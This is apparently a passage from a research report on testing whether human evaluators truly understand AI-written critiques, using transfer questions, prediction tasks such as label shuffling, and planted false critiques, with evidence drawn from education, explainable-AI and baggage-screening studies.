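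The next question describes a near miss, a case that looks like the flaw but lacks its cause:

> An AI has 5,000 measurements on 50 people, 25 of whom have a disease. It keeps the 100 measurements that vary most across all 50 people, then cross-validates a classifier built from them. Does selecting the measurements first make the reported error too low?

The answer is no, although the numbers and the order of the steps match the original analysis. The selection doesn't use anyone's diagnosis, so it can't favour measurements that happen to match the diagnoses of the people left out.

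The third question asks for the smallest repair. The supervisor lists the steps of the original analysis and asks what minimal change would make the reported error trustworthy:

1. Rank the 5,000 measurements by their correlation with the disease in all 50 people, and keep the top 100.
2. Divide the people into groups.
3. Leave out each group in turn, train a classifier on the others and test it on the group left out.

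Ruth would move step 1 inside step 3 and rank the measurements using only the people who are not left out. Daniel might swap steps 1 and 2 to separate the people before selecting anything, but the ranking would still use everyone's labels, so the error would still be about 3%. The supervisor should ask for the smallest repair because Daniel could suggest starting again with new patients, which would also work, without knowing which step was at fault. If the critique already states the repair, the supervisor can instead ask for the smallest repair to the scan study, which is to keep all of each patient's data in the same set.

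### Telling understanding from suspicion

The near miss identifies evaluators who have learned only to be suspicious. The table shows how four kinds of evaluator would judge the two studies.

| Evaluator | Scan study (flawed) | Variance study (sound) |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the flaw | Flawed | Sound |
| Suspects every study | Flawed | Flawed |
| Trusts every study | Sound | Sound |
| Looks for a resemblance to the original analysis | Sound | Flawed |

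An evaluator who suspects everything would do as well as Ruth if the supervisor asked only about the scan study, and one who trusts everything would do as well as her if the supervisor asked only about the variance study. Daniel, who judges by resemblance, would get both questions wrong.

One pair of questions is not enough, because an evaluator may have memorised the textbook rule that selection is sound if it ignores the labels. That rule is enough to answer the variance question but is little help with the scans, where the AI selects no measurements. Further pairs should therefore vary the setting as well as the verdict.

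### Questions about proofs and programs

Mathematics students can often recite a proof without following it. In 2012, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues published a model for testing proof comprehension that uses seven kinds of question. Three are about particular lines: what a term or statement means, what logical role a statement plays, and what justifies a claim. The other four are about the whole proof: its main idea, how it divides into parts, how its method could work elsewhere, and how it applies to a specific example.

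A question about one line of the earlier proof that there is no smallest positive number could ask why half of the supposed smallest number is positive. A transfer question could ask students to use a similar method to show that there is no largest number below 1. They would have to consider the number halfway between the supposed largest number and 1. The positive whole numbers would be a near miss, a similar case where the argument fails because half of 1 is not a whole number.

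Programming students sometimes submit working code they don't understand, because they copied it or kept changing it until it passed the tests. In *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically*, Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021) proposed that a computer write questions about each student's program. It would store question templates with blanks, such as "How many times does the loop on line __ repeat?" It would analyse the program to see which templates fit, run it to collect facts such as the values of variables, and use these to fill in the blanks and work out the answers. The paper had no working system to test, but later research supports its premise. According to *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024), beginners may write correct programs and still fail simple questions about them, and a similar proportion of students starting a second course do the same.

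To adapt this method to critiques, a program could read the AI's code, identify which steps use the labels and fill in a template such as "Would the reported error still be misleading if step [N] had used only [other data]?" The correct answers would come from the code and not from the critic model, which may be wrong. But the questions that are easiest to generate and mark may reveal the least about understanding. A student can pick out the variable names in a program without understanding it, whereas many of the questions Lehtinen and colleagues suggest about a program's purpose need open answers that someone has to mark.

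### Comprehension scores for AI-written code

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) used questions like these to test how well 54 computer science students understood code that an AI had helped them write. The students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that provided only short, generic snippets. A language model then generated questions about each student's own code.

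| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

The groups did about equally well only on the questions about changes, which are the closest to transfer questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not its code. Students may also have worked out the answers from general knowledge of web programming, since they could see the relevant snippet. That can't be the whole explanation, because agent users did worse on the questions about purpose, which also showed the snippet.

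Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested understanding by planting errors in code. Their 35 participants wrote one short program themselves and another with a language model's help, then looked for errors in both and in a third program they had never seen. They found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written themselves, 80% in the model-assisted code and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. Part of the advantage with familiar code came from memory. Participants said they had found 59.3% of the errors they caught in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% for the model-assisted code.

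Other studies measured what people learned while working with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers use an unfamiliar code library, with or without an AI assistant, and then take a 14-question quiz. The researchers tried five versions of the quiz beforehand to check that each question correlated with the total score and that no question gave away the answer to another. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, programmers who used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. But *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found no significant difference between people who modified existing code with GitHub Copilot (48%) and without it (52%).

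AI can also improve comprehension if it explains the code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a study in which programmers answered 90.2% of questions correctly when a tool attached short explanations to newly generated code, compared with 65.0% when they used an ordinary chatbot.

In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students' ratings of how well they understood their code explained about a third of the variation in their scores. This relationship is stronger than most reading experiments have found, but it was measured across different people, some of whom knew that an agent had done most of the work. It does not show that one person can tell which of several programs, or critiques, they understood best.

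Evaluators, like programmers, usually have the material in front of them. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) left the code visible during its quiz but allowed only two to three minutes for four questions, so that participants could not wait until the quiz to read the code. A similar limit could stop evaluators from skimming critiques and studying only the ones they are quizzed on.

### When people understand but do not transfer

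The main objection to transfer questions is that people often fail to use ideas they understand. The best-known evidence comes from *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), in which participants had to work out how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they passed through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

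In one experiment, 27 students first memorised three stories. In one, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, because a large force would set off mines on the roads. When Gick and Holyoak told students that one of the stories might help with the tumour problem, 11 of 12 (92%) found the solution. Without that hint, only 3 of 15 (20%) did. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so the students without a hint mostly failed to see that it was relevant.

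Another experiment tested the same people before and after the hint. Of 37 students who read only the fortress story, 16 (43%) found the solution without the hint. Twelve of the other 21 found it once they were told to use the story, for a total of 76%. None of the students who had read an irrelevant story improved, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain. In Pedone and colleagues' (2001) summary of Gick and Holyoak's 1980 and 1983 experiments, about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, about 30% with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% after the hint.

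If a supervisor had treated every failure without a hint as a lack of understanding, they would have misjudged more than half of those 21 students. The risk is greatest for far questions, like the one about fund managers. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people are much less likely to transfer ideas between different subjects unprompted when the cases also look different.

A supervisor can largely avoid this problem by asking about a similar study and giving a hint, such as "Does the objection you have just read also apply here?", so that Daniel doesn't have to notice the connection himself. If he still fails, it is more likely that he did not understand the flaw, but he may just lack some knowledge about the new case. For example, he could understand the critique but fail the scan question because he doesn't realise that two scans of the same patient look alike. The supervisor can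 check whether he knows this with a separate question about scans.

Even with a hint, people transfer an idea less often when the two problems differ in structure. In an experiment where everyone who read a story also received a hint, 76% found the solution after reading about the attack on the fortress, but only 49% did after reading about a general who used the same plan to stage a parade. One failed question is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator did not understand the critique, and the supervisor should try another case.

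Questions without hints are still useful if the evaluator will later have to find flaws that no critic has pointed out. The supervisor can ask first without a hint and then with one. An evaluator who succeeds only after the hint probably understands the flaw but might not notice it in practice.

Hints may also lead people to apply an idea where it does not fit. In a further experiment, Gick and Holyoak asked students to solve the general's problem themselves before the doctor's. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups to the fortress one after another, 42% then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the other students. That would not work, because the rays would still affect the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Gick and Holyoak had asked for every idea, including rejected ones, so some students may not have thought it would work. Still, a supervisor should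 give the same hint with near misses as with flawed studies, and word it so that "no" is as natural an answer as "yes".

### Allowing for guesses

An evaluator who guesses between "flawed" and "sound" has a 50% chance of being right about one study and a 25% chance of being right about both the scan study and the variance study. With *k* equally likely options per question, the chance of guessing all *n* answers correctly is (1/*k*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The supervisor could offer four options for each study, two calling it flawed for different reasons and two calling it sound for different reasons. If the repair question also had four options, the chance of guessing all three answers correctly would be 1.6% (1 in 64).

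Longer tests can allow some mistakes. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, someone who guesses every answer would pass 5.5% of the time with two options per question and 0.04% of the time with four.

Guessing also inflates scores. Suppose a person knows a share *u* of the answers and guesses the rest. Their expected score is *s* = *u* + (1 − *u*)/*k*, which gives

*u* = (*ks* − 1) / (*k* − 1).

When Balepur and colleagues asked students which of two snippets was theirs, agent users scored 59% and chatbot users 96%. Corrected for guessing, these scores suggest that agent users knew the answer about 19% of the time and chatbot users 92%. The raw scores therefore understate the gap between the groups.

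The formula assumes that people guess blindly, but they may rule out some options from the wording alone. To check for this, Balepur and colleagues had two students answer 12 questions without seeing the code. They scored 38%, below the 50% expected by chance, so the wording did not give the answers away.

The formula also can't correct for a consistent bias. If half of the studies are sound, an evaluator who calls every study flawed would score 50%, no better than chance.

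## Prediction tasks

In a prediction task, a person says what will happen in a particular case before seeing the result. The case must be one where the explained idea determines the outcome. A supervisor can mark the prediction by running the case, whereas marking a transfer question requires working out the right answer in advance, which the supervisor may get wrong.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

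AI researchers adopted prediction tasks to test explanations of how a model behaves. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly judged such explanations on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed several experiments, including two in which people simulate the model.

In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The prediction has to match the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change in the input to change the output. For example, if a bank's model refuses a loan, the person might answer that the model would have approved it if the applicant had missed no payments.

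Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned the counterfactual task into a prediction task as well. They changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the model's output for the new version. This was easier to do at scale than collecting people's own changes, and later researchers have mostly used this form.

The participants were 32 undergraduates, who made 2,166 predictions about two models. One model classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The film-review model had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants predicted how it would classify a version with some words swapped, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The model also classified this version as positive. Three of six answers were right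 without an explanation, and five of six were right with explanations that picked out words such as "funny".

Explanations rarely helped this much. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds. One raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income model, and another raised it by almost 10 points on counterfactual questions. These were the only statistically significant gains in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate benefits from the other kinds. Participants' ratings of how well an explanation showed the model's reasons did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

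### Why the answer has to stay hidden

A correct prediction is evidence of understanding only if the person had no easier way to reach it. The easiest way is to copy the answer from the explanation, since many explanations of a model's output include the output. Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining some cases and testing people on others, but they found three earlier studies that had tested people on the cases just explained to them. Participants also have to commit to a prediction before they see the result, because hindsight would make the result seem more predictable than it was.

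People can also predict a model's outputs by assuming that it is right. Anyone who can tell a positive review from a negative one would correctly predict most of an accurate classifier's outputs without knowing how it works. Hase and Bansal therefore chose the cases so that the model was wrong on half of them.

A participant may know enough to predict the model's output before reading the explanation, so studies usually ask for the prediction twice. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and then sees the same material with the explanation added. The explanation's contribution is the accuracy in the second phase minus the accuracy in the first.

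The explanation also has to determine the answer to the prediction question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes an explanation that said you can tell whether A will outlive B by comparing their lifespans. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", but others disagreed because the explanation did not mention either animal's lifespan. The researchers decided to count a case only if the explanation logically entailed an answer. Few critiques would pass that test, since a sentence about held-out labels entails very little for someone who doesn't know what cross-validation is. A supervisor therefore has to decide what background knowledge an evaluator should have.

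### Predicting without naming the rule

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared people's predictions with their accounts of the rule behind them. They showed 200 people jagged line graphs that an AI had supposedly sorted into class A and class B. Each graph was random except for one stretch, 15% of its length, where the researchers had added a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The random parts contained peaks and valleys of a similar size, so the added one was hard to find unaided.

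A coloured overlay marked the stretch that decided the classification. It showed people where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. The researchers wrote the classification rule themselves instead of using a real AI, so they could control exactly how correct each explanation was.

One group saw overlays in the right place. For the other three, the researchers shifted the overlay so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the important stretch. Everyone practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's decision after each prediction, then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI had used.

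| Correctness of the explanations | People | Average accuracy | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The two groups with the least correct explanations did clearly worse than the group with fully correct ones, and hardly differed from each other. The comparison between the groups with 85% and 100% correct explanations was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 points worse to 2 points better for the 85% group.

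The averages don't show how much accuracy varied among the 51 people who had fully correct explanations. Of these, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, an accuracy of at least 0.8, while many of the others stayed near chance. Someone guessing would get 16 or more right only 0.6% of the time, so nearly all of the 23 must have learned something. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 0.75.

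Only 12 of the 23 people who reached 0.8 named the right rule. Nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. Of the 14 people who named the rule, 12 reached 0.8, so naming it was much better evidence of being able to predict than the reverse. A supervisor who used only predictions would have passed 11 people who could not name the rule.

Some of those 11 may have understood more than they wrote, since the shape of a line is hard to describe. Two coders who sorted the descriptions initially disagreed on 27 of the 200. Others may have learned which shapes went with which class without forming an idea of the rule. Baer and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory for these reasons. It still fits the view of Speith and colleagues that understanding consists of several abilities, of which prediction is only one.

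In the 85% group, by contrast, seventeen people named the right rule, but only eight of them reached 0.8. The overlay often covered part of the wrong stretch, so a person could know that peaks meant A and still look at the wrong peak. A wrong prediction may therefore come from poor information about the case, so a supervisor should check that the evaluator has the facts before concluding that they did not understand the idea.

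Participants' self-ratings were only weakly related to their accuracy. They rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked, and with all conditions combined, no rating had a correlation with accuracy above 0.24. The correlations were highest, between 0.28 and 0.43, in the group with fully correct explanations. In the group with the least correct explanations, where participants predicted barely better than chance, 37% still agreed that they understood the AI.

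### Confidence before and after the test

A prediction test might at least show people how little they have understood. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* with participants who played private lenders. An AI estimated each applicant's risk of defaulting on a loan, and coloured shading showed how much each detail, such as a poor credit history, had raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 worked alone online. At each stage, participants rated how well they understood the AI on a seven-point scale adapted from the original experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth.

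| Average rating after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants did badly on the prediction questions, averaging 2.85 correct with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Answering the questions did not make them less confident. Online, their confidence dropped by a large amount only when they saw how their answers compared with the AI's, at which point 67% lowered their rating.

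This may be because people can always answer a multiple-choice prediction question. People can notice that they are stuck when they try to write an explanation, as the moderated group apparently did, but picking "61–80% risk" gives them no sign that anything is wrong. An evaluator would therefore need to see the outcome to learn from a prediction task, and the supervisor should reveal it only after collecting all the predictions that depend on it.

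A drop in confidence doesn't show that the new rating is accurate. Online participants who got five of the eight questions right, far more than they would have by guessing, also tended to lower their ratings. Chromik and colleagues suggest that these participants had expected to do better.

### Predictions and real decisions

People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its output, but they can ignore it when making their own decisions with the AI's help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this difference matters. Both tasks concerned whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients in a photographed meal. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its decisions either by showing four meals it had classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients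 it had recognised.

In the first experiment, 183 people saw a meal's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In the second, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and decided for themselves whether the meal was above the fat limit. The two kinds of explanation worked about equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with explanations that showed similar meals, but only 48% of the time with explanations that listed ingredients.

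The prediction task had not shown this difference, even when the AI's explanations were wrong (40% and 41%). People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted it more when it showed similar meals, while those who made their own decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients, the explanation that left them more exposed to its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

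They think that people making decisions relied on the AI to avoid the effort of checking the ingredients. Evaluators could do the same with critiques. An evaluator who knows that a prediction question is coming may trace the flaw carefully, then skim the next critique and mark it "valid". Passing the test would show what the evaluator can do when they try.

However, the experiments compared kinds of explanation, and different people took part in each, so they don't show whether the people who predict best also make the best decisions. A supervisor choosing evaluators would want to know that.

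### Language models in place of people

Recruiting people for prediction tasks is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models as the predictors. But a language model may be able to do the task without the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this when language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography.

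The cases were chosen so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5. On several sets of texts, language models scored above 0.7 when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories. To reach 0.7, a predictor that matches all the classifier's correct outputs must also match 40% of its mistakes. The language models could do this apparently because the same texts misled them. Adding explanations raised their scores only slightly.

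The content of the explanations made little difference. In a comparison of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the idea of a dentist with terms such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "scholarship" and "professor". Both methods led to the same average score, 0.712.

Hiding the category names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", stops the language model from answering directly, but an explanation can then score highly by revealing what "Class 0" means. Poché and colleagues built an explanation that only named the category, and it beat all the real methods. They recommend including such an explanation in every experiment of this kind, along with more cases that the classifier gets wrong.

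In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), two language models wrote short explanations of a program's forecast of a household's electricity use for a given week, then acted as readers. Explanations from the same models had scored well in an earlier study, averaging 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility.

In one task, the readers saw the forecast and judged how large its error would be, which is not quite forward simulation. They were right 41.7% of the time with the underlying figures alone and 39.2% when they also had the written account. In another, the researchers changed the three most influential inputs and asked whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. The readers were right 53.3% of the time without the account and 57.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Both results are too imprecise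 to rule out a modest benefit from the account.

The accounts did more harm when the researchers corrupted the inputs. Readers recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without an account, but only 15% with one. The accounts described the corrupted figures as if they made sense. In a separate comparison, an account of the wrong week raised readers' confidence about as much as an account of the right week.

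There is also evidence that explanations do help. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked a model yes-or-no questions and had it explain its answers. People and language models then predicted its answers to altered versions of the questions, such as "Do some birds fly?" in place of "Do all birds fly?" Explanations improved the predictions of both. The average gain was about 31 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve because it predicted better without explanations.

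Part of that gain may come from a greater willingness to answer. On one set of questions, the weaker model scored 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it could decline to predict. But the two studies also gave their readers different kinds of information. The accounts of electricity use described figures the readers already had, whereas an explanation of why a model answered "yes" can reveal facts and assumptions that the answer doesn't.

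This does not make language models good substitutes for evaluators. Suppose a developer tests whether the critique of the 100 predictors teaches people anything by trying it on a language model trained on many statistics textbooks. The model may predict the flaw's consequences perfectly with or without the critique, while Daniel cannot predict them in either case.

### Shuffling the labels

In the studies above, people predicted what a model would output. With a critique, it is more useful to ask them to predict what the flaw will do to a result. For the 100 predictors, the supervisor could ask:

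> Someone shuffles the labels, so that a random 25 of the 50 people count as having the disease. The AI repeats its whole analysis with these labels, starting with the selection of the 100 measurements. Will the error rate it reports be well below 50%, about 50% or well above 50%? What if it selects the measurements again in each round of cross-validation, using only the people who are not left out?

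The original procedure will still report an error of about 3%, because some measurements will match the shuffled labels by chance, just as some matched the real ones, and the procedure will select them. The measurements in this example were already noise, so the average error after shuffling should be the same 3% that Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman found in their simulations. The corrected procedure will report about 50%, because the labels of the people left out no longer influence the selection.

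Daniel may well get the first part wrong. He accepts that the 3% is invalid, and he knows that nobody can predict random labels, so he expects an error of about 50%. This would be right for new patients, but the supervisor asked what the procedure would report. He can't infer from his rule about separating test data that breaking it makes the reported error too low, or that the effect is large enough to produce 3% from random labels. He also still trusts the cross-validation.

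The same reasoning gives him the right answer to the second part, so the corrected procedure alone would not distinguish him from Ruth. Adding a near miss, selection by variance, helps catch people who think any early selection lowers the error.

| Evaluator | Original procedure | Corrected procedure | Selection by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the flaw | Well below 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
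| Thinks random labels always give 50% | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Thinks any early selection lowers the error | Well below 50% | About 50% | Well below 50% |

Someone who guessed would get all three right about 4% of the time (1 in 27). An evaluator could also predict correctly because they had seen this trick in a statistics course, or because they had noticed, without knowing why, that the original procedure tends to give low numbers. Some of Baer's participants similarly predicted well with the wrong rule in mind. The supervisor should therefore ask for a reason along with the prediction.

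The options are broad because Ruth doesn't know that the measurements are noise. She might think the original 3% error was partly due to a real link with the disease, and so expect a somewhat higher error once shuffling removes that link. She would still be sure the error would be far below 50%.

### Running the prediction also tests the critique

Once the evaluators have answered, the supervisor can run the code. If the original procedure reports a 3% error on shuffled labels, it is reporting success where none is possible, so the 3% in the AI's analysis is worthless as evidence. If it reports about 50%, the critic was probably wrong, or the flaw was too small to matter. A low error alone would not show that the selection step was the cause. The corrected procedure shows that it was, because it changes only that step and its error rises to about 50%.

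The same run would expose the false critique of the second analysis. That analysis selected its predictors by variance, so with shuffled labels it would report an error of about 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the critique's claim that the selection used the held-out labels. An evaluator who had accepted the critique and predicted a low error would then see the mistake. Teach-back could miss it, because someone who explains a false critique fluently can earn full marks.

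The supervisor should repeat the shuffle many times and average the results, which takes little compute for an analysis of this size. With 50 people and a true error rate of 50%, chance alone would typically move the reported error from a single shuffle by about 7 percentage points in either direction, and sometimes by twice as much. Evaluators must not have access to the code until they have answered, because anyone who can run the code can answer without understanding it.

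### Flaws with nothing to run

Many critiques don't lead to an outcome that anyone can produce on demand. A critic might object that a summary leaves out the main event of a story, that a legal argument relies on the wrong precedent, or that a plan is unfair to some of the people it affects. An evaluator can understand these objections, but there is no procedure to repeat with the flaw removed.

A supervisor can sometimes create an outcome for evaluators to predict. For the summary, evaluators could predict which questions about the story people will get wrong after reading only the summary. Someone who understands why the missing event matters should be able to identify those questions. But the supervisor would have to recruit readers and write the questions, which is a lot of work for one critique. Asking evaluators to predict an expert's verdict would be easier, but it would test how well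 they know the expert's views, and the expert could be wrong.

The effects of other flaws take too long or cost too much to observe. If a critic claims that a proposed drug trial uses too low a dose, a prediction about the trial may take years to check. A critique of a company's plan to train a large model may be impossible to test without training the model twice. Small-scale versions can help, but then the evaluator has to predict the result of the small version, where the flaw may have a different effect.

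Prediction tasks therefore suit critiques of code, statistics and other work that a computer can rerun. A supervisor who used only these tasks would learn a lot about how well Daniel understands data analysis, but almost nothing about how well he understands objections to summaries, legal arguments or plans.

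## Building a test from the four checks

Prediction tasks and the other three checks each have different gaps, so a test of an evaluator should combine checks that people pass and fail for different reasons.

| Check | Ability it samples | How someone can pass without understanding | How someone can fail despite understanding | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach-back | Explaining the flaw in one's own words | By repeating the critique, a textbook or a chatbot's answer | By expressing it badly, perhaps in a second language | A few minutes per critique, plus a rubric and someone to apply it |
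| Self-explanation prompt | Giving the reason for a step while reading | By taking the reason from the prompt | By explaining silently, or correcting a mistake only later | Little extra reading time, but slow and uncertain marking |
| Transfer question | Telling whether the flaw occurs in a new case | By guessing or applying a memorised rule | By knowing too little about the new case | Seconds to mark, but slow to write, because flawed cases need near misses to go with them |
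| Prediction task | Working out what the flaw does to a result | By guessing or remembering the result from elsewhere | By lacking facts about the case | Seconds to mark once someone has run the case, which many critiques don't allow |

Self-explanation prompts are the hardest to mark and probably the best for teaching. A supervisor could use them to train evaluators and score only the other three checks.

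### How the evidence adds up

Suppose that 85% of evaluators who understand a flaw pass a question about it, as do 25% of those who merely accept the critique. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for critiques. If 100 evaluators understand the flaw and another 100 merely accept the critique, 85 of the first group and 25 of the second would pass. So 85 of the 110 who pass, or 77%, understand the flaw.

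The same calculation is easier to extend to more questions in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an evaluator understands by 0.85 / 0.25, or 3.4. If a second question is independent of the first, passing it multiplies the odds by 3.4 again, which takes even odds to about 11.6 to 1, or a probability of 92%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.15 / 0.75, or 0.2. The table gives the probability that an evaluator understands after three independent questions.

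| Questions passed | If half of evaluators understand | If one in five understands |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 98% | 91% |
| 2 of 3 | 70% | 37% |
| 1 of 3 | 12% | 3% |
| 0 of 3 | 1% | Under 1% |

When few evaluators understand a critique, someone who passes two out of three questions therefore probably did not understand it.

Two questions about one critique are rarely independent. Daniel may know the textbook rule that selection is sound if it ignores the labels, and he could use that rule to pass two questions about selection steps. Suppose that among people who passed the first question, 90% of those who understand the critique and 60% of those who don't also pass the second. The second pass then multiplies the odds that he understands by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 77% to 84%, instead of the 92% it would reach if the questions were independent. If the second question is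 the first one reworded, everyone who passed will pass again and the supervisor learns nothing new. A prediction, a transfer question and an explanation should overlap less than three questions of the same kind, especially if they use different settings.

### Planted false critiques

An evaluator could pass every question and still accept whatever the critic model outputs. To check for this, testers can plant critiques they know to be false among true ones and see whether the evaluator accepts them.

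Daniel might be shown the second analysis, which selected its predictors by variance, with the first analysis's critique about held-out labels attached. If he has by now learned why the problem it describes would be a flaw, he can predict the flaw's effect, recognise it in the chest scans and explain it to a colleague. But if he assumes that the critic has read the code correctly, he will mark the critique "valid" without checking it. Comprehension questions test whether he knows what follows if the critique is true, so they can't reveal that he never checked whether it was. Recchia and colleagues expect such deference to become more likely when evaluators believe that an AI knows more than they do.

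The planted errors in *EduPanel* are the nearest existing example. The researchers showed 12 teaching experts an AI's scores for videos, after moving some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong and asked how far they agreed with each score. A randomly chosen correct score would get a higher agreement rating than a randomly chosen planted one only about 77% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had originally changed 34 scores but discarded eight because the experts' consensus was unclear or spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. Planted critiques need the same screening, to confirm that each one is false and that the evaluator can find this out from the material provided. For the variance analysis, that means supplying the code or a description of how the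 AI chose the predictors.

The critique must also look like the others. The best source is probably mistakes that people have caught the critic making in ordinary use. Moving a true critique to an analysis that lacks the flaw, as in this example, also keeps the wording genuine.

People can miss errors in a plausibly worded statement. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and their colleagues gave 86 programmers short AI-written statements in code of what a function's output must satisfy. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct statements but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. They were more confident when the statements came with poor explanations than when they came with none. People who thought aloud during the task often compared each clause with the documentation, which may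 be why they missed errors of logic. Daniel could check the false critique the same way and find that the analysis does contain a selection step, labels and held-out cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent also ran generic checks and stayed confident while missing defects.

### Evidence from baggage screening

Airports have used planted errors for decades. In threat image projection, a computer adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the images of real bags and records whether the security officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who noticed more of them also did better when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.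 A detection rate one standard deviation higher went with nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing such a test. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure how people handle real ones, at least in a visual search.

The method needs many items. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not chance. It took about 100 planted images per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images. They found that the Spearman–Brown formula described the growth in reliability well. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

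*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If 100 items give a reliability of 0.7, ten items give only 0.19. Ten planted critiques would therefore reveal very little about Daniel, assuming that evaluators differ from each other about as much as the officers did. With two planted critiques in his daily queue of 40, he would need 50 working days to judge 100. But if 50 evaluators judged ten each, their 500 verdicts would estimate the group's false acceptance rate to within about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person contributes several verdicts. Planted critiques can therefore show that a system of evaluation is failing long before they can show which evaluators are.

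Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had officers rate a sample of planted images for visible artefacts, and Buser and colleagues put the share that looked unrealistic at about a third. Officers also detected planted images more often than real smuggled items, so an evaluator's score on planted critiques may overstate how well they catch the critic's real mistakes.

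Officers in the airport system find out immediately whether a suspicious image was planted, and if it was, they inspect the bag again without it. A supervisor likewise has to keep verdicts on planted critiques out of the training data and tell evaluators which critiques were planted. But an officer who learns immediately that no image was planted may assume that the bag is safe, and an evaluator may assume that a critique is true after learning that it wasn't planted. It would be better to tell evaluators at the end of the day.

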